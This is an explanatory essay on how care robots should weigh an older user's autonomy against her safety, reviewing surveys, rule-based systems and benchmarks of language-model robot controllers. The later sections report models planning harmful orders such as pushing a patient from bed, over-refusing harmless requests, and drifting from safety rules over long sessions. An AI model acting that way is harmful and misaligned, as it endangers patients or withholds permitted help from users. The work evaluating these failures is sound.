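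Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes a poll by the think tank Open Roboethics Initiative, with 325 responses. In one case, Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. She tells the robot to bring her a drink. More than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if she owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else owned it. Answers about a severely obese man who asked for junk food followed the same pattern. Of those who thought the robot should always obey a patient who owned it, almost half said it should never obey one who didn't.

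Yet when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, the poll's respondents were evenly split. Ownership doesn't change what a drink would do to Emma, but it might affect what she can fairly demand. A hospital that lends her a robot could refuse to let it serve alcohol, much as a nurse could refuse to pour her a drink. But Emma can't fetch a drink herself, so she may go without, whereas Mrs Lind could still get her own tea if her robot refused.

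### Where older people and carers differ

People often assume that older people want independence and privacy, while relatives and carers want safety. The review *Ethical framework of assistive devices* cites a study that found this difference among families and carers. Some focus-group discussions fit the same pattern. One British paid carer would have told Louis that he had to accept the alerts or lose the support that kept him at home. The Swiss caregivers were more worried than the residents about walks back from therapy.

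But the older people in the ACCOMPANY groups also wanted the robot to call for help when Louis couldn't get up. Draper and colleagues describe some of them as openly paternalistic about serious falls. In Switzerland, a relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". Relatives there were more protective than residents about some private information. Residents were generally willing to let the robot use their life stories for small talk, but all the relatives objected to it having information about the family.

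Carers don't all agree with each other either, as the Korean answers about filming show. They also have interests of their own. When a resident of the Swiss home goes missing, staff have to leave other residents to search, so their wish for the robot to walk the missing person back is partly about fairness to everyone else.

The ACCOMPANY carers also tended to expect older people to resist a robot. The older participants did not question having one, but objected to particular things it might do, such as treating Nina like a naughty child. A designer who asked only carers might therefore make a robot easier to accept in ways that older people didn't care about, and leave in the behaviour they disliked.

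### Imagining a robot and living with one

Most of these participants were judging robots they had never used. The Swiss team showed a working robot to three residents and discussed their reactions, but seeing a demonstration is very different from having the robot around every day. The residents might also have spoken more freely about their care without a member of staff in the room.

People can have preferences about a real robot that they would be unlikely to think of while discussing a story. For example, participants in Leven and colleagues' trial liked resting a forearm on the robot. But the trial did not test what the robot should do when someone refused its help.

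General attitudes may also change with experience. In one survey across 27 European countries, more than half the respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care, yet studies of people who had used care robots generally found positive attitudes. Using the robots may have reassured participants, or people who dislike robots may have been less likely to take part. To find out what users want when values conflict, researchers would need to place robots in homes for months and record which offers people accept, which functions they switch off, and what they later regret. Kim and colleagues planned a long-term home trial of their robot. The trial could answer some of these questions if users could change the robot's rules.

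### What majority opinion can justify

Suppose a survey found that 80 of every 100 older people would want a robot to call someone after they had been on the floor for ten minutes. Mrs Lind may be one of the other 20, and the survey would not show that she was mistaken, because other people's answers don't determine what she prefers or how she would feel. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, she could be wrong about what is good for her, but so could the majority. Draper and Sorell suspect that some of the paternalism in their groups reflected general attitudes to older people.

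Majority opinion is much more useful for choosing a default, because the robot has to do something before it knows what its user wants. Suppose 80 of 100 people want it to call, the other 20 never do, and half of each group never change the original setting. A robot that arrives set to call will leave 10 people with a setting they don't want, compared with 40 if it arrives set not to call.

The less popular setting can be the better default, because one mistake can be much worse than the other. If only 30 people wanted the robot to call, setting it to call would leave 35 people with the wrong setting, compared with 15 if it were set not to call. Calling would still be the better default if going without wanted help were more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unwanted call, as it surely is when the person would otherwise spend the night on a cold floor.

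People's opinions give much weaker support to a setting that the user can't change. If most people want a call, that is a reason to expect that Mrs Lind does too, but it no longer applies once she has thought about it and said no. Making the robot call anyway would need a different justification, such as evidence that she doesn't understand the danger or that her choice would unfairly burden her daughter. The daughter's views are good evidence of that burden, but they don't show what is best for her mother.

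Draper and Sorell also think that general information about older people isn't enough for setting up a robot in someone's home. They want providers to reach an individual agreement with each user, ideally after talking face to face, and to give her a trial period. For Mrs Lind, this could mean first setting the robot to call after she has been on the floor for ten minutes, then asking her a few weeks later whether she wants to change that. The studies contain less about whether the robot should hold her arm. One Swiss therapist wanted a robot that residents could lean on when they felt dizzy, but that doesn't mean the therapist wanted one that takes hold of them.

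## How care robots and language models make the choice

A manufacturer that has chosen a default still has to program it into the robot. Researchers have worked on this for about twenty years. Some early systems learned a rule from ethicists' judgements. Other designers wrote the rules themselves, and some designers now let a language model pick the robot's next action.

### A rule learned from ethicists

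The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with a problem from medical ethics, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Their 2006 program MedEthEx, written with Chris Armen, described each option by how far it satisfied or violated the duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. Each duty's score was a whole number from −2, for a serious violation, to +2, for the greatest satisfaction.

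In one case, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine. Accepting his refusal does badly on avoiding harm, but it is still right because the decision is fully his own. This kind of dilemma allowed 18 combinations of levels. The Andersons gave the program the answers for four of them, and it searched for a rule that fitted. The rule it found was that the worker should challenge a refusal only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do the patient some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The rule also gave the answers that ethicists agreed on in the other 14 cases.

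The Andersons then applied this approach to a robot that reminds people to take their medicine, and in 2010 they had it running on a Nao, the small humanoid now on trial at the Broca hospital. The robot starts with information from a doctor, including when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, and how long that harm takes to develop. Suppose the harm from missing a heart tablet rises steadily from 0 to 2 over four hours. After one hour it is only 0.5, so the robot might not remind the patient yet. As the harm grows, it outweighs the intrusion of another reminder, and later the greater intrusion of telling the doctor. The harm from missing a vitamin tablet might never become that great.

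On a night when Mrs Lind is clear-headed, the rule from MedEthEx would have a robot accept her refusal of its arm. On a night when she is confused, the robot might try again to persuade her. Both responses seem right, and the rule never has the robot use force. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and while a broken hip is surely a −2, it is unclear what to enter for a 1 in 2,000 chance of one. The program's 14 correct answers show only that it could reproduce the opinions of ethicists, who were not the people refusing treatment.

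### Waiting outside the bathroom

*A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) proposes seven test cases for care robots, including the Andersons' medicine case. Ramanayake and Nallur found no evidence that any robot then on sale could reason about such conflicts. In another case, a patient lets a robot watch him at night only from the far side of the room. The robot notices an odd movement but is too far away to be sure, and has to decide whether to go closer against his wishes. In a third, a resident with a monitoring robot visits a bedridden neighbour, who would then be on camera in her own room.

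Ramanayake and Nallur want manufacturers to state explicitly how their robots resolve each conflict, so that a care home can choose a robot that suits its principles. They don't prescribe the right answers, and they warn that a robot could handle all seven cases and still not be ethical. Being explicit would be an improvement, but a care home's principles may differ from its residents'.

One of their cases resembles Mrs Lind's. A woman tells her monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom. The robot could obey, ignore her, or wait outside and go in only if she takes unusually long. They suggest, for example, waiting for her normal time plus one standard deviation. If the lengths of her visits follow a normal distribution, about 16% will be longer than that. With four visits a day, the robot would walk in on her about twice every three days when nothing was wrong. Waiting until three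 standard deviations past her normal time would reduce this to about twice a year, but could leave her on the floor for longer if she fell. Calling through the door after the shorter wait would avoid most of the intrusions and add little delay.

Ramanayake and Nallur later simulated a care robot that normally follows fixed rules but may bend one when this would serve the people involved better. For example, a robot with a rule to keep a resident in sight could stay outside the bathroom when she asked. They reported that their robot upheld autonomy better without sacrificing the residents' good. This is only modest evidence, because simulated residents can't dispute how researchers score their autonomy. Such a robot also needs some rules that it may never bend. If it could bend the rule that it must let go of Mrs Lind's arm when she asks, it would be most likely to break that rule when she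 most wanted to be free.

### Rules with an "unless"

A defeasible rule holds unless a stated exception applies. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) write such rules as "when A then B unless C", call the exception a defeater, and work out a set of rules for a robot whose user refuses medicine.

Townsend and colleagues find the rules with a decision ladder, a kind of diagram that grew out of the engineer Jens Rasmussen's work on how people make decisions. The left side goes up from an alert to a diagnosis. For example, a timer goes off, the robot tells the user that her medicine is due, she refuses, and the robot checks whether the medicine is critical to her health. At the top, someone compares the options with the goals, which here are preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The right side goes down from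 the chosen goal to the tasks and procedures that carry it out. Townsend's team thinks today's robots can handle the lower parts of the ladder but not the top, so people have to decide in advance which goal takes priority, and the robot carries out their choice.

The resulting rules prioritize preventing harm for critical medicine, such as insulin, and autonomy for the rest, such as vitamins. Townsend and colleagues wrote the rules in plain language and then in a programming language for robot rules, but the two versions don't quite match.

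| Refused medicine | Rule in plain language | What the printed code does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Gives it and calls support within one minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Hold off for two hours, then give it and call support | Gives it and calls support within one minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Hold off for two hours, then give it and call support | Gives it and calls support at any time within two hours |
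| Not critical | Don't give it, and count the refusals | Counts the refusals |
| Not critical, refused ten times | Call support and restart the count | Calls support and restarts the count |

The mismatch in the second row arises because the code makes an exception only when urgency is below medium. In the third row, a robot that gave the medicine after five minutes would satisfy the code but not the plain rule. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and easy to find because the rules are short and readable. A similar mistake would be much harder to find among a language model's billions of numerical settings.

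A more serious problem is that the rules for critical medicine apply whether or not the user can decide for herself. An adult with capacity may refuse insulin, even if refusing is likely to kill her. Under these rules, the robot would give it to her anyway, and Townsend and colleagues don't describe how it would do so against her will. They acknowledge that real cases might require assessing the user's state of mind. The rule format could easily include this exception: when she refuses critical medicine, then call support, unless she understands what refusing will do to her.

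Mrs Lind's robot could have rules of the same kind. One might be "when she gets up at night, then offer an arm, unless she has already refused it that night". Another might be "when she has refused it, then walk within reach, unless she tells the robot to keep away". These rules don't cover the night when her daughter is staying and is already holding her arm. Townsend and colleagues accept that their method provides a way to add exceptions but can't guarantee that anyone has thought of them all. They also accept that no ranking of the rules will suit every situation. Even "do no harm" should perhaps give way when the harm is trivial and preventing it would require grave interference.

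Their paper is a worked example and leaves for future work the interviews that would supply real priorities. They first include patients among the people to consult, but later describe the relevant experts as doctors, nurses and carers. Leaving out the patients would be a mistake, because whoever supplies the priorities decides whether the robot accepts a refusal.

### Care values in a navigation program

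Designers also make such choices in parts of a robot that don't seem to involve ethics. For the graduation project *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) spent time with the engineers at a Dutch robotics company and tried to build the values of good care into the way a wheeled robot moves around people.

Interviews showed that engineers and care staff used the same words differently. One engineer described attentiveness as a sensor raising an alarm when a patient leaves the bed. For a carer, it meant a robot moving along with a person and inviting her to join in. Landuyt therefore broke each value down into something an engineer could build. Responsiveness became movement that shows where the robot is going, attentiveness became a system that gives people priority over furniture, and justice became the ability to adjust to different places.

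The navigation program considers 250 possible paths every twentieth of a second, looks three seconds ahead, and scores each path with a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × (cost of distance from the goal) + w₂ × (cost of obstacles) + w₃ × (social cost)

The social cost stays low while the robot keeps to one side of an approaching person and rises sharply if it switches sides, which discourages switching back and forth. The robot's base can slide sideways, but people couldn't tell where it was heading when it did, so Landuyt made it turn first, even though this was slower.

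The weights were harder to find. The thesis presents them as adjustable, but the code Landuyt inherited fixed them at 11 for politeness (keeping to one side) and 2 for efficiency (getting closer to the goal). The two scores may be on different scales, so these weights alone don't support Landuyt's conclusion that politeness counted 5.5 times as much as efficiency in the robot's choices. If two paths typically differed by 0.1 on politeness and 1 on efficiency, politeness would contribute 1.1 to the comparison and efficiency 2. The discovery still matters because someone had decided how the robot should trade politeness against efficiency, and nobody could change that decision without editing the program.

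Twenty people then compared this yielding program with a standard one in a busy hallway, a narrow passage and an emergency. In the hallway and the passage, participants from hospitals preferred the standard program because it kept predictably to its lane, and they often found the yielding one erratic. Those from elderly care preferred the yielding program and saw the standard one's stopping and waiting as a failure to respond to people. Both groups preferred the yielding program in the emergency.

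These numbers are small, and the published breakdown of participants lists only two user or support representatives. The program meant to be more considerate also often brought the robot within 45 centimetres of a person. The thesis recommends wide safety margins for care homes in one place and narrow ones in another. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that one setting will suit every building. Mrs Lind's hallway differs from both a hospital corridor and a care home, so her robot would need its own settings, and she should be able to change them.

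### Language models and harmful orders

A language model can turn an order in ordinary words into a list of actions for a robot, so nobody has to write a rule for every situation. It therefore matters which orders the model will refuse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a description of a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, along with 11 skills the robot could use. It then received one order and either planned the actions or refused.

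The test contained 270 harmful orders, 30 for each of nine kinds of wrongdoing, such as abuse, theft, privacy violations and delays in an emergency. One order was to push a patient out of bed, and another was to ignore an alarm that was sounding. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke them.

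| Models | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| All 72 models | Mean 54.4%, from 6.3% to 98.1% |
| 26 proprietary models, which people use through the developer's service | Median 23.7% |
| 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Median 72.8% |
| Claude models | Mean 13.5% |
| Gemini models | Mean 28.0% |
| GPT models | Mean 36.9% |
| Llama models | Mean 80.7% |

Even the best model gave an unacceptable response to 17 of the 270 orders. Models were generally better at refusing plainly destructive orders than plausible ones, such as an order to adjust a medical device. Newer models tended to do better, and the newest ones tested were from April 2026, so later models may do better still. Among open-weight models, larger ones also tended to do better. Extra training on medical text made no significant difference. Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than the general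 models they were paired with.

A designer might want to run an open-weight model inside a home robot so that Mrs Lind's conversations never leave the house. But based on these results, that model would probably obey many more harmful orders than a proprietary one.

A robot could avoid all violations by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each order as a harmless one. The 72 models refused 11.9% of these on average, and 44 refused fewer than 10%. Across all the models, refusing harmful orders was not significantly correlated with refusing harmless ones. Within both the Claude and Gemini families (seven models each), however, models with fewer violations refused more harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them, and a robot that did this would be a poor helper for someone who can't easily do the task herself.

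Nakao and Takemoto tested a reminder to behave responsibly on the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, but the models' average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3% of the harmless orders, up from 7.0%.

These figures describe plans that no robot carried out, so they don't measure injuries. GPT-5.4 judged the responses and was also one of the models tested. Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 of its judgements by hand and found them broadly consistent with their own. This is reassuring, but 45 is a small share of the more than 19,000 responses to harmful orders.

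### When the risk is her own

Mrs Lind wants to take a small risk herself, not to have her robot hurt anybody, so a model's score on harmful orders is weak evidence of how it would respond to her. The same words can call for opposite responses. A hospital robot should refuse to ignore an emergency alarm in a room with three patients. But if Mrs Lind gets out of bed, sets off her own movement sensor and tells the robot to ignore it, the robot should normally obey. A model trained only to do well on the hospital test might learn to override her.

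The test doesn't cover this conflict under another name either. In the Association's code, the principle that Nakao and Takemoto label "freedom of choice" is about a doctor's freedom to choose whom to treat, not a patient's freedom to refuse treatment. None of the test's orders violates that principle anyway.

The scoring of harmless orders would also need to change. A model that asks for unnecessary human confirmation gets a worse helpfulness score, though this doesn't count as a refusal. That makes sense for an order to bring water to a thirsty patient. But when Mrs Lind says "I'm off to make some tea", asking whether she would like an arm to lean on may be the most helpful response.

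A better test for Mrs Lind's robot would use closely matched cases. In one, she tells the robot to leave her walking frame by the bed and explains that she might fall but hates using it. In another, she gives the same order but insists that she has never been unsteady. In a third, she tells the robot to take away her sister's frame. A good model would accept the first order, check what she understands in the second, and refuse the third unless her sister agreed. The model would be too compliant if it obeyed all three orders and too protective if it refused them all. Testers would also need to repeat each case with a small and a large chance of a fall, to see whether the model's response changed.

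### Written constitutions and lists of rules

Some developers try to guide a language model with written principles. In 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for robots in office buildings and used a "robot constitution" to rule some out. The constitution drew on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, including the one against injuring people. It also ruled out tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. These limits were sensible for trial robots in an office, but in Mrs Lind's home they would stop the robot from holding her arm or boiling the kettle, so she would have to walk alone even if she wanted help.

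The company's researchers later had models write constitutions, using material such as hospital injury reports, and amend rules that were too crude. In 2025 they reported that their best version agreed with people's judgements in 84.3% of cases on their own benchmark, a higher rate than human-written constitutions achieved. Matching common opinion is a reasonable way to catch obvious dangers, but it can't show what Mrs Lind herself would accept.

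A written rule also helps only if the model keeps following it. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested four language models on five rules for controlling a humanoid near people. The robot had to stop if its camera failed, slow to 30% of full speed within a metre of a person, stop within half a metre, sit down when its battery fell below 15%, and stay inside its workspace. Each model went through ten sessions of 100 commands, with invented sensor readings in place of a real robot.

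Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. When someone asked the robot to move too fast near a person, only Gemini consistently moved at the permitted speed, which was more sensible than refusing to move. Replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary reduced other faults in all three models, but it nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's rule violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 a session. This is worrying for a home robot, which would need to remember what Mrs Lind told it months ago. These are small or older models, and the tests on a physical robot are still under way.

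Bajrami and colleagues took their five rules from a standard for industrial robots. The half-metre rule would prevent a robot from ever taking Mrs Lind's arm or handing her a cup. The battery rule would be dangerous if she were leaning on the robot when its charge reached 14%. A care robot that followed factory rules perfectly could therefore be useless, or even unsafe.

### Fixed checks around a language model

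A simple program can enforce a speed limit consistently. Bajrami and colleagues would therefore use such programs to enforce rules that a sensor can check, and language models to handle goals that are hard to define, such as approaching a seated person gently. Several designs from 2026 divide the work in roughly this way.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed system, SafeGate, which is based partly on ISO 13482, the safety standard for care robots. A language model first lists what could go wrong with an order, checking the task, then the surroundings, then the person. For each, it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards and for dangerous consequences. It also lists important missing information. The system then matches each hazard to precautions in a human-written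 library.

A fixed program makes the decision. It rejects the order if there is a severe hazard that no precaution can prevent. It defers to a person if it is unclear whether a precaution can prevent a severe hazard, if the library has no entry for a hazard, or if a critical fact is missing or uncertain. Otherwise it allows the order with a "contract" of conditions. For fetching tea, these might require the robot to keep the cup upright throughout, hand it over only when Mrs Lind is seated, and halt if someone steps into its path. Another program checks the conditions before and during the task.

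Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with other systems on 230 orders. SafeGate used GPT-4o for its analysis, so the results for GPT-4o alone give some idea of what SafeGate's extra structure adds.

| | Safe orders accepted | Unsafe orders accepted | Ambiguous orders deferred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
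| SELP, an earlier safety system | 85.5% | 26.0% | It cannot defer |
| RoboGuard, an earlier safety system | 74.7% | 39.0% | It cannot defer |

SafeGate was much better than GPT-4o alone at letting ordinary requests through, but much worse at asking for help with ambiguous ones, such as an order to bring someone a bottle when nobody has said what is in it. This is a serious weakness for a care robot, which should ask for help in many of the hard cases.

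The perfect score on unsafe orders comes from 100 examples. A system that accepted 3% of unsafe orders would have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 100. SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a separate simulation, but all were hazardous, so a system that blocked everything would have done equally well. Obi and colleagues describe the results of the tests on a physical robot but give no figures.

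The decision program is fixed, but it can act only on the hazards that the language model lists. If the list omits an overfull cup, the program can't reject an action because of it. After a violation, SafeGate halts the robot and blocks every further action, which isn't always safe. Halting works well for a robot carrying a towel, but a robot supporting an unsteady woman in a hallway needs to get her to a chair first.

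SafeGate considers a person's age, mobility and state of mind, but not whether the person has accepted a risk. Suppose Mrs Lind wants to walk without her frame and tells the robot to take it back to the bedroom. The language model would probably list a fall as a severe consequence. If the library had no entry for such a fall, the program would hold the order until somebody added one. If there was an entry but the model had judged the fall unpreventable, the program would reject the order, however well she understood the danger. SafeGate also examines only what the robot might do, so it would not count the harm of refusing her.

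The same mechanism could protect her decisions if designers added them to the contract. The contract could allow the robot to take her arm only after she has agreed to it that night. It could also require the robot to loosen its grip as soon as she says "let go", then stay within reach unless she sends it away. A fixed program would enforce both conditions, so the language model could suggest, explain and persuade, but could not make the robot keep holding her.
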